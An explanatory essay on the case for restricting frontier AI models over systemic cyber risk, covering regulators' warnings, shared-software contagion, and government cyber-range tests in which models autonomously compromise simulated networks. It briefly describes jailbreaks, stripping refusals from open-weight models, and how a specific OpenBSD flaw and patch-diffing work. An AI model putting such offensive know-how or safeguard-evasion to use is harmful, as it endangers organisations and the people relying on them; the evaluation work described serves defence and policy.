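# The systemic cybersecurity case for restricting frontier AI models, and the costs of restriction

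## The argument and the terms it uses

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. The systemic cybersecurity case for restricting them is that they could help attackers disrupt many organisations at once, in banking, health care or power supply, so governments should limit who may use or release them. Critics doubt that such limits can last long, and suspect that they do more harm than good while in force.

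The dispute became practical on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the general public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on the model's abilities and risks, attributes the decision largely to the model's skill in cybersecurity. According to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's testers worried less about the model finding flaws in software than about its ability to turn them into working attacks and join the pieces into a complete break-in. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, could name only one precedent, GPT-2, an early text generator that OpenAI at first held back out of general caution, without knowing what harm it might do.

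Anthropic gave limited access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme covered eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic did all of this by choice. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling risk as models grow more capable. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* describes the US administration as leaving such judgements to developers at the time.

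Governments then had to decide whether they should make such judgements themselves. By the end of April the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to extend access to its Mythos model to 120 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Accounts of the motive differ. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, attributed the opposition to security risk. The Journal's report mentioned a shortage of computing power, which an Anthropic spokesperson denied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Rostoum also observed that Anthropic had begun to act like a regulator by setting the terms of disclosure, access and deployment itself. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, favoured what it called "controlled acceleration", which means getting strong tools to vetted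 defenders faster than criminals can adapt. The World Economic Forum's *Anthropic's Mythos moment* pointed out that there were no globally agreed rules on who should have such a model.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that can be used to break its security. The formal definitions are a little wider. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the reporting of flaws, uses the term in *Vulnerability* for any conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy. NIST, the US standards institute, uses it in *vulnerability* for weak procedures and internal controls as well as weak code.

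For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that has a reputation for security and runs on firewalls. The flaw had been there for 27 years, in the code that two computers use to tell each other which pieces of a message have arrived. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain how it worked in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. The code checked that the end of a reported range made sense, but did not check the start. An attacker could send a start value about two billion positions away from any real one. This made the arithmetic overflow, so the system treated the same number as both too low and too high. It then tried to write to a memory address that did not exist, and the machine crashed.

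An exploit is the code or procedure that turns a vulnerability into a working attack. Exploiting the OpenBSD flaw takes little more than connecting to the machine and sending the wrong numbers. Other flaws are much harder to exploit, such as a 16-year-old error that Mythos Preview also found in FFmpeg, a video library that nearly every major video service relies on. The error lets an attacker write only a few bytes outside the allocated memory, which Carlini and colleagues thought would be difficult to turn into a working exploit. According to Just Security, attackers have historically exploited only about 5 or 6 per cent of discovered vulnerabilities. The skill of building exploits therefore matters separately from the skill of finding flaws.

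A patch is a software maker's fix for a flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not know about or has not fixed; the name refers to the number of days the maker has had to work on it. Software remains vulnerable until its owners install the patch. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) uses "N-day" for a public flaw that only some machines have patched, and "patch gap" for the period in which the rest stay exposed. The WannaCry attack of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft issued the relevant patch.

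Finding a flaw helps both attackers and defenders because their work is the same until the last step. In Anthropic's tests, researchers gave the model a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where the program might break, ran it to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration of the flaw. A maintainer needs such a report to write a patch, and an attacker could use it to start building an exploit. Both sides will also pay for flaws. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) describes a legal market, in which firms pay researchers "bounties" for flaws in their own products, and a black market in zero-days and stolen credentials.

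Even a patch helps attackers as well as defenders. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, see which lines changed, and work out which flaw the change was meant to fix. This used to take scarce specialists weeks, and defenders relied on that delay.

Carlini and colleagues report that the hacking ability of Anthropic's model was an unintended result of general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and that the improvements that made it better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them. If that is right, a developer cannot easily train a model to do the first without the second. Carlini and colleagues compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to find crashes. When fuzzers were first used at scale, people feared that they would help attackers. They did, but they have since become a standard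 defensive tool. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to become one too, after a rough period in which attackers may have the advantage.

### Closed models, open weights and safeguards

A government's options for restricting a model depend on how people access it. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls and lets customers send requests to them, so it can monitor and limit what customers do, or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

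Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train the model to refuse, and many add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. Some users look for a jailbreak, a way of getting the model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. The developer of a closed model can notice a jailbreak and fix the weakness it exploits. Someone who holds the weights of an open model can retrain it until it no longer refuses, and can run it without a classifier.

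Developers can also vary the safeguards by customer. On 9 June 2026, less than three months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against its use for hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes a companion model, Claude Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted and is for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Releasing a model only to users approved by the developer or a government is called vetted access. Since October 2026, Anthropic has run vetted access in three tiers, and security teams apply for the tier that matches their work.

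### Five premises and a conclusion

Set out in full, the argument for restriction runs as follows.

1. Organisations share software and depend on one another, so a single cyber event can harm many of them at once.
2. Frontier models give their users the means to cause such events.
3. Developers left to themselves will hold back too little.
4. Few organisations have the capability, so restriction can keep it from attackers for a useful time.
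5. That time is worth more than the restriction costs.

Therefore, governments should restrict frontier models.

Several official bodies have endorsed parts of this argument. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) oversees the EU's financial system as a whole, and its note *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) amounts to an official statement of the first two premises. The board reasons that banks use much the same technology, so one flaw can expose them all, and that frontier models make such flaws quicker to find and cheaper to exploit. It also distinguishes systematic risk, in which attackers hit many institutions independently, from systemic risk, in which the attacks together impair what the financial system can do. Premise 1 is about systemic harm.

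The International Monetary Fund's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) makes a similar case about shared software and adds a version of premise 4, that advanced cyber capabilities are not widely available for now. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) makes a point close to premise 3 when it mentions "limited private incentives for adequate cyber risk management". That phrase refers to the private sector's spending on its own protection, so the claim that AI developers likewise release too much needs its own evidence.

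Agreement on the danger does not settle the policy either. The IMF recommended stricter supervision, controls that stop a breach from spreading, and practice in recovery, and it doubted that temporary containment could replace durable defences. According to *When machines attack*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, financial authorities are mostly tightening their existing cyber rules rather than writing special ones for AI. Someone can fully accept premises 1 and 2 without supporting restriction, because the case for restriction also depends on the other three. If developers held back enough voluntarily, government restrictions would add nothing. If attackers could get an equally good model elsewhere, restricting this one would gain no time, and any time gained is worth little unless somebody uses it to improve defences.

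"Concentrated" capability can mean that one model is powerful enough for a single user to do what used to take a team of experts, which is the sense premise 2 relies on. It can also mean that only a few organisations hold such a model, which is the sense premise 4 relies on. If someone published an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, each copy would be just as powerful, so premise 2 would stand, but thousands of people would hold one and premise 4 would fail. Over time, power also tends to increase as models improve, while scarcity tends to decrease as competitors catch up. Aldasoro and colleagues observe that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed comparable skills within weeks of the Mythos announcement. The ESRB uses "concentration" in a third sense, for the reliance of many banks on a few suppliers of AI, cloud services and software, which belongs with premise 1.

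### What "restrict" can mean

People who want governments to act on frontier models may be asking for different things. The mildest measure is testing before release, in which officials or outside evaluators examine a model before the public gets it, and the developer may then release it unchanged. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, takes this approach. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the order encourages but does not require developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access, and states that it does not create a licensing regime. By the start of July, five large developers had agreed to submit models to a federal testing centre, according to Kutler and Weldon's *Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

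A government can also limit who may use a model, by profession, employer or nationality. A company adopted such a limit voluntarily in Project Glasswing, and the US government imposed one through an export order in June 2026. The most drastic demand is for a ban on releasing, or even building, a certain kind of model.

These demands need different amounts of support. Testing only delays access to the model, so it requires little more than a reasonable suspicion that premise 2 is true. The five premises are meant to justify limiting who can use the model. A ban on release or development needs stronger support for premise 5, because it also denies the model to defenders, who would have used it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. In much of the public dispute over Mythos, people confuse these demands. They cite evidence for testing a model as a reason to withhold it, and they direct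 objections to a ban at people who asked only for a test.

The main counterargument is based on diffusion. Other developers, including Chinese ones that publish their weights, have repeatedly matched leading American models within months, so restricting one model only buys time, as Just Security concedes. Critics add that if that time is short, attackers lose little by waiting, while defenders and allies without approved access lack the tool they need to prepare.

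## What makes a cyber risk systemic

Systemic cyber risk is the risk that one cyber event impairs many organisations at once, or spreads between them, so that a service society depends on, such as payments, hospital care or electricity, fails. Bateman, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls the term vague and notes that no definition is widely accepted. Financial regulators have the firmest definition because they can base it on existing law. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Systemic cyber risk* (2020) uses the EU's legal definition of systemic risk, which is the risk of a disruption to the financial system that could seriously harm the wider economy.

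Size alone does not make a loss systemic. A company can lose billions while its competitors keep operating and take on its customers. Frequent losses are not necessarily systemic either. EU financial firms reported nearly 5,500 serious IT incidents of all kinds between January 2025 and the end of September 2026, according to Dagens PS's *Riksbanken varnar för AI-hot mot bankerna* (2026), and people could still make payments. Even a catastrophic loss may be confined to one place. If hackers caused an explosion at a chemical plant, people might die and the plant might never reopen, but other plants would keep running. A systemic event can also cost each victim very little. If card payments failed across a country for two days, the average shop would lose two days' takings, and many people would have trouble buying food.

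### A thousand firms and one flaw

Suppose that each of 1,000 firms has a 1 per cent chance each year of a cyber attack that costs it $10 million. On average, attacks hit ten firms a year and cost them $100 million in total. This average is the same whether or not the attacks are connected, but the total varies much more from year to year if attacks tend to hit many firms at once.

Suppose 1,000 insured firms each have a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a given year. If the losses are independent, the number of victims has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.15 firms, which is about $31 million in losses. More than 20 firms would suffer losses in the same year less than once every 500 years, so an insurer with $200 million on hand could pay every claim in nearly every year.

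Now suppose that all 1,000 firms run the same program and that a single flaw in it is the only source of losses. Each year there is a 1% chance that every firm is hit, with losses totaling $10 billion, and otherwise no firm loses anything. The mean annual loss is still $100 million, but the standard deviation is now about $995 million. An insurer that charged each firm the fair price of $100,000 a year would need 100 years of premiums to pay for one bad year, which could come before it had collected them.

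Insurers pool risks to make their total claims more predictable. When firms' losses are independent, insuring four times as many firms only doubles the standard deviation of total claims, so the total varies less relative to its size. Insuring more firms that share the same flaw only increases the losses in a bad year, because the flaw can affect all of them at once.

Real firms fall somewhere between these cases. If ρ is the correlation between any two firms' losses, the standard deviation is the figure for independent losses multiplied by √(1 + 999ρ). A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to detect by comparing two firms' records, yet it more than triples the standard deviation, to about $104 million. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to about $316 million. An insurer could therefore badly misjudge its exposure even if it estimated each firm's own risk correctly.

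Another reason regulators worry about the second case is that when all thousand firms stop working, customers have nowhere else to go and every firm wants the same repair crews. When only ten stop, their customers can go to the other 990, and there are enough specialists to repair ten networks. The $10 billion covers only the firms' own losses, so it understates the harm if they are banks or hospitals, whereas an equally correlated loss among garden centres would hardly be systemic.

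### Shared software

A common-mode failure is the simultaneous failure of many systems because they share a flawed component. Dan Geer and six other security specialists gave the classic warning about such failures in *CyberInsecurity* (2003), a paper on Microsoft's dominance of desktop computing. They borrowed the term "monoculture" from farming, where a single disease can kill a whole field of genetically identical plants. Computers that run the same operating system have the same flaws, so an attack that works on one works on the rest, and each infected machine can help infect others. Among other remedies, they proposed a rule that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry.

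The economics favour the attacker. Finding a flaw and building an exploit is expensive, but the attacker can then reuse the exploit at almost no cost, while defenders have to patch every machine. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected about 230,000 computers in more than 150 countries within days, through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already released a patch for. Britain's National Health Service lost the use of some computers and MRI scanners. According to the ESRB, the attack ended early largely because a security researcher discovered a "kill switch" in the malicious code.

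Sharing software also has an advantage, since one patch protects everyone who installs it, but patching carries its own risk. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, explained in a letter to a parliamentary committee that if AI uncovers many more flaws, firms and their suppliers will have to change and test their systems much faster (*Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, 2026). Mistakes in that work, he wrote, could cause outages across connected systems even without an attack.

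The IMF notes that closed programs written for the financial industry are harder to target than open-source ones, though it expects this protection to erode quickly. Meanwhile, organisations are adding AI as a new shared component. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that hospitals, banks and power companies may all depend on the same AI models, cloud services and update channels. Tampering with one of these could affect organisations that are otherwise unconnected.

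### Suppliers and payments

Contagion does not require a shared flaw. One organisation fails, and others fail because they were relying on it.

Banks are an obvious example, because they make many of the day's payments with money that other banks sent them earlier that day. In *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022) study what would happen if an attack interrupted these payments. In what they call a "pre-mortem", they assume that an attack has succeeded, rather than estimating how likely one is, and trace the damage through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks. In their main scenario, the attacked bank still receives payments but cannot send them, so other banks run short of money.

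Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that an attack on any one of the five most active banks would impair 31 per cent of the network on average, and considerably more on some days. (An earlier draft put the figure at 38 per cent.) The damage grows if other banks notice and hold on to their own money. The payments that banks then fail to make can exceed two and a half times the country's daily GDP. A simultaneous attack on a group of small banks could also impair a significant part of the network.

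These figures describe how far a successful attack would spread, but not how likely one is, and a central bank could lend to the banks that ran short. Still, they show how a fault at one institution could disrupt the whole financial system within a working day. The ESRB expects the loss of a payment system to do far more damage during market turmoil than on a quiet day. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025), in *When It Rains, It Pours*, criticise earlier research for treating cyber incidents and financial conditions as independent.

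Suppliers pass on failures in much the same way. All 14 countries that responded to the ESRB's 2018 survey of its members reported weak oversight of suppliers. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that in November 2026 the Bank cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason for banks not to depend on a single provider. A bank that follows this advice still needs electricity and telephone lines, and Bailey includes both sectors among the things financial stability depends on.

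### A bank that cannot show its balances

Loss of confidence can do more damage than the attack that caused it. The ESRB worked through a hypothetical case in which attackers get into a large bank by exploiting flaws in its software and infiltrating the staff of its IT contractors. They watch for months and quietly sabotage the backup procedures. Then, on a sensitive date, they make many unauthorised payments and wipe a large number of account balances.

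The bank suspends payments and tries to restore the data using its emergency plan, but finds that the plan no longer works. Companies do not receive money they are owed, and most customers who try to withdraw cash cannot. In the more severe version, the attackers announce that they can do the same to other banks, which gives customers of healthy banks a reason to withdraw their money.

A bank hit by a cyberattack may have plenty of money but be unable to show whose it is, whereas in an ordinary bank run people doubt whether the bank has enough. Emergency loans from the central bank would help only while people regarded the bank as solvent and the disruption as temporary. According to the ESRB, the tipping point comes when banks go from being unable to lend to one another to being unwilling. Banks that trust each other can work around a broken system for a few days, but they will not try if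 they expect large losses.

A cyber incident can become systemic without an attacker. In another of the ESRB's scenarios, a botched software update stops a big bank's payments, and false rumours of a cyber attack cause much of the further damage.

This mechanism is so far mainly theoretical. The cyber risk chapter of the IMF's April 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* found no significant "cyber runs", but it did find modest and somewhat persistent withdrawals from smaller American banks after attacks. Most reported losses were small, around $0.5 million, but the size of extreme losses had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. Losses that large could threaten a single firm's funding or solvency, though the chapter recorded no case of them bringing down a financial system.

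### What regulators said about AI in 2026

Financial authorities mostly see frontier AI as a way to carry out familiar attacks faster and more cheaply. In May the IMF called cyber risk a "potential macro-financial shock", because an attack on several institutions at once could disrupt payments and force firms to sell assets in a hurry. In July the ESRB declared frontier models a source of systemic risk to the EU's financial system, as Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026) reports, and the European Central Bank wrote to the large banks it supervises. In August the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 set up after the 2008 crisis to monitor cross-border risks, called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for global finance, according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate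 concern’*.

In *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026), Banco de España allowed that Anthropic's Mythos model might be no great advance on existing tools. It said the model would still be another step in the steady improvement of attackers' tools, and that several such tools together could affect the whole system.

These warnings deserve some weight because the people who issued them can see confidential information about banks' defences. But the warnings are not all independent of one another. Bailey runs the Bank of England and chairs the FSB, and the institutions' officials sit on many of the same committees. The warnings are also forecasts. The ESRB acknowledged that data on the models' real-world performance were limited, although it found the available evidence consistent.

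The Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how firms cope with disruption, and is preparing an exercise in which authorities respond to several cyber incidents at once, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, is also considering whether to require stronger means of recovery for the most important services. A bank might have to show that it can rebuild its systems from bare machines in an isolated environment, or keep a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service. These measures would help after an accident or an attack, whatever tools the attacker used.

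### NotPetya, CrowdStrike and a large theft

NotPetya is the closest thing to a systemic cyber attack so far. In June 2017 attackers used a back door in updates to M.E.Doc, an accounting program with about 400,000 users in Ukraine. The malicious code then spread through trusted network connections, using known flaws in Windows. It took down the network of one large Ukrainian bank in less than a minute. It scrambled or wiped files beyond recovery, although it looked like ransomware, which scrambles files until the victim pays. It spread worldwide through companies with offices in Ukraine, including the drug maker Merck and the shipping company Maersk.

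The usual estimate of the damage, about $10 billion, is a rough figure from the White House. It matches the bad year in the example of the thousand firms. The attack spread far beyond its first victims. In Ukraine it disrupted several banks, the central bank and the main stock markets, so it arguably counts as systemic there, although the ESRB found that official and press accounts of the impact differed. It did not affect major financial institutions or markets outside Ukraine.

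Maersk had 15 to 20 per cent of the world shipping market, and it seems to have recovered its data only because one server happened to be offline at the time. The ESRB thought that if Maersk had lost the data permanently, the world economy might have suffered.

The CrowdStrike outage had no attacker. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty update to a program that watches Windows computers for signs of intrusion. The computers crashed, and many would not restart. By the time the company withdrew the update 78 minutes later, it had crashed about 8.5 million machines by Microsoft's estimate, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. But those machines supported a large share of important services, because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.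 Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

That met the definition of a systemic event for a few days, at least in air travel. The faulty update was itself a security measure, so this was also the kind of accident that Bailey now fears from hurried patching. The damage was fairly easy to undo because the data were still there. Technicians could delete one bad file and restart the machine, often by hand, and most machines were working again within ten days. If an attacker had reached the same machines and wiped their disks, recovery would have taken much longer.

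A single theft, even of billions of dollars, is unlikely to be systemic, because somebody else gains the money the victim loses and the records of who owns what usually survive. The ESRB found it difficult to imagine fraudulent transfers large enough to threaten the financial system. It cites the 2018 theft of $13.5 million from Cosmos Bank in India, which criminals carried out through false transfers and 14,000 cash withdrawals made in 28 countries within two hours. They had penetrated the bank deeply enough that they could have done much more damage, but the trouble did not spread to any other bank.

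### Why there has been no collapse

Sceptics can point out that no cyber event has yet brought down a financial system or a country. Bateman describes past high-impact events as "largely manageable". Organisations recover by using backups, switching to paper and borrowing staff. According to the ESRB, a crisis would require a severe initial shock and several aggravating factors at once, with no effective means of containing them.

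Most attackers do not want a collapse. A ransomware gang needs victims who can pay and a payment system that works. A government might want to wreck an enemy's banks, but it would have to expect retaliation, and its own banks may depend on the same software and markets.

The absence of a systemic cyber event so far is weak evidence against the risk. If such an event had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of seeing none in 20 years would still be about 82 per cent. WannaCry and NotPetya also ended partly through luck.

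Those who fear frontier AI also reply that skilled labour has been the real limit on attacks. Few people can break into a well-run network, and they can attack only a limited number at once. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that fairly unsophisticated people can now rent a model to do work that once needed teams of experienced operators, and can run it continuously and in parallel. According to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026), the British finance ministry, central bank and financial regulator said jointly in May that current models already exceeded "what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and did so faster and more cheaply. Aldasoro and colleagues put the price of one attempt at a full attack at $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models, though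 weaker models complete fewer of the steps.

If this is right, it undermines the point about motives. Terrorists and political activists are more likely than thieves to want disruption for its own sake, and they have generally lacked the skill to cause much of it. Easily available expertise could also make losses correlated without any shared flaw. The losses of the thousand firms in the example are independent partly because no gang has enough people to attack them all in the same week. Someone who could run a thousand capable attacks in parallel would remove that protection, even if every firm used different software.

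The reply is weaker against the point about recovery. The people behind NotPetya were skilled, yet their attack did not become a global crisis because most victims could rebuild. Woodward and Rogoyski also observe that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which a careful organisation can fix. Defenders are short of skilled people too. A hospital that cannot afford a security team might gain more from a capable model than a criminal gang that already has experts would.

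## What frontier models can do to computer networks in tests

Most of the evidence for premise 2, that frontier models give users the means to cause systemic cyber events, comes from tests in simulated networks. The best-known tests are by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked AI models' hacking ability since 2023.

AISI uses two kinds of test. A capture-the-flag task tests a particular skill by having a model exploit a weakness in a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". A cyber range is closer to a real break-in. The model has to carry out a whole attack, which can take dozens of steps on many machines, and a single missing skill can stop it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which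 no model could complete before April 2025.

### The Last Ones

AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them. The builders planted a chain of vulnerabilities, so a full attack is possible. The model starts with access to the network, so it does not have to get past the outer defences. It can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write.

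In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic. Both models were still making progress near the token limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised their scores.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. That improvement alone is weak evidence that the newer version is better, because if the two were equally good, a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour would still occur by chance nearly one time in five. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second range built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the older version had never done. The older version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network,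 so its failure was little evidence of how well it could handle industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

These networks were easy targets because they had no defenders or defensive software, and the tests didn't penalize a model for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

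### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence authority, helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists the range's protections, which include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for signs of attack.

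AISI planted no route through this network, so nobody knew beforehand whether a model could find one. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without a login. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research section and gave it no hints. To succeed, the model had to produce the correct password data for the section's main administrator account, so the result didn't depend on a grader's judgment.

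AISI announced on 1 December 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished; an unrelated technical fault cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the median cost of a successful run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The median run took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra.

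A model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, so the streak does not show that success is certain. Still, this performance is far more reliable than anything Mythos Preview did on the easier range. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

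The models also formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

The result comes with a long list of caveats:

- The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that the public versions have.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team and no AI system watching for intruders or responding to them.
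- AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards login secrets, because they did not work well inside the simulation.
- The systems lacked security patches from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They still had no login, but AISI described the position as one of "assumed compromise".
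- The goal was narrow, and the network was small. It ran entirely on the company's own premises, while most real organisations use cloud services.

The router mistake limits the result most, because AISI meant to test whether a model could break in from outside but instead tested what it could do once partly inside. The result is still useful, since many real attackers first get in with a stolen password or a deceptive email. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test both starting positions separately.

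Some differences from real life made the test harder. The models had no internet connection, and the network had no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old machines that real companies accumulate. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought the test network might be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh also warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

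### Time horizons

Ranges are expensive to build, and once every new model solves a range, it can no longer be used to compare them. To follow progress over several years, AISI uses a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by the time a human expert would need. If a model completes nearly all ten-minute tasks, 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and few eight-hour tasks, its 80 per cent time horizon is one hour, however long the model itself takes.

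AISI calculates the horizon from its capture-the-flag tasks. It timed human experts on over a third of them and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over the years. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes.

AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024. This revision raised the estimated growth from about 2.8-fold a year to about 5.9-fold. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

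Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and the measure began to fail. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so AISI could tell that its horizon was long, but not how long. In May AISI could not tell whether the two models had started a faster trend or were a one-off jump, and its blog listed no newer doubling time by late November.

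Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested models against ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculated 4.2 months for software tasks from data published by METR, a research non-profit. The estimates use different tasks, token limits and required reliability, so they are not interchangeable, but all of them mean that the horizon at least quadruples in a year.

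The token limit in AISI's time-horizon tests probably makes the best models look weaker than they are. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times that limit. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave up to 12 models much larger budgets than usual on seven sets of tasks. Newer models generally gained more from the extra budget than older ones. If that holds for hacking, a trend measured at a small fixed budget may understate how fast ability is growing as well as its current level. The budget also matters for decisions about access, because scores at a small budget suggest what an attacker with little money could do, and scores at a large budget suggest what a government could do.

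### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

Developers judge for themselves how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, ties safety measures to a model's abilities. Under OpenAI's framework, a model's cybersecurity rating rises from "High" to "Critical" if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened and important real systems, without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a complete and novel attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

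OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and its other earlier models no higher than High. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. The framework requires stronger safeguards for Critical models, both during development and before release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and at first limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

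Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in building exploits from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it also tested Astra on 20 serious flaws first made public between June and August 2026. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. Astra built working exploits much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

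In assessments led by human experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and turned them into working exploits. This is strong evidence of skill, since many people have already searched such software for flaws. It is weaker evidence that the model can work "without human intervention", because the experts may have steered it, whereas nobody steered it on Zero Energy.

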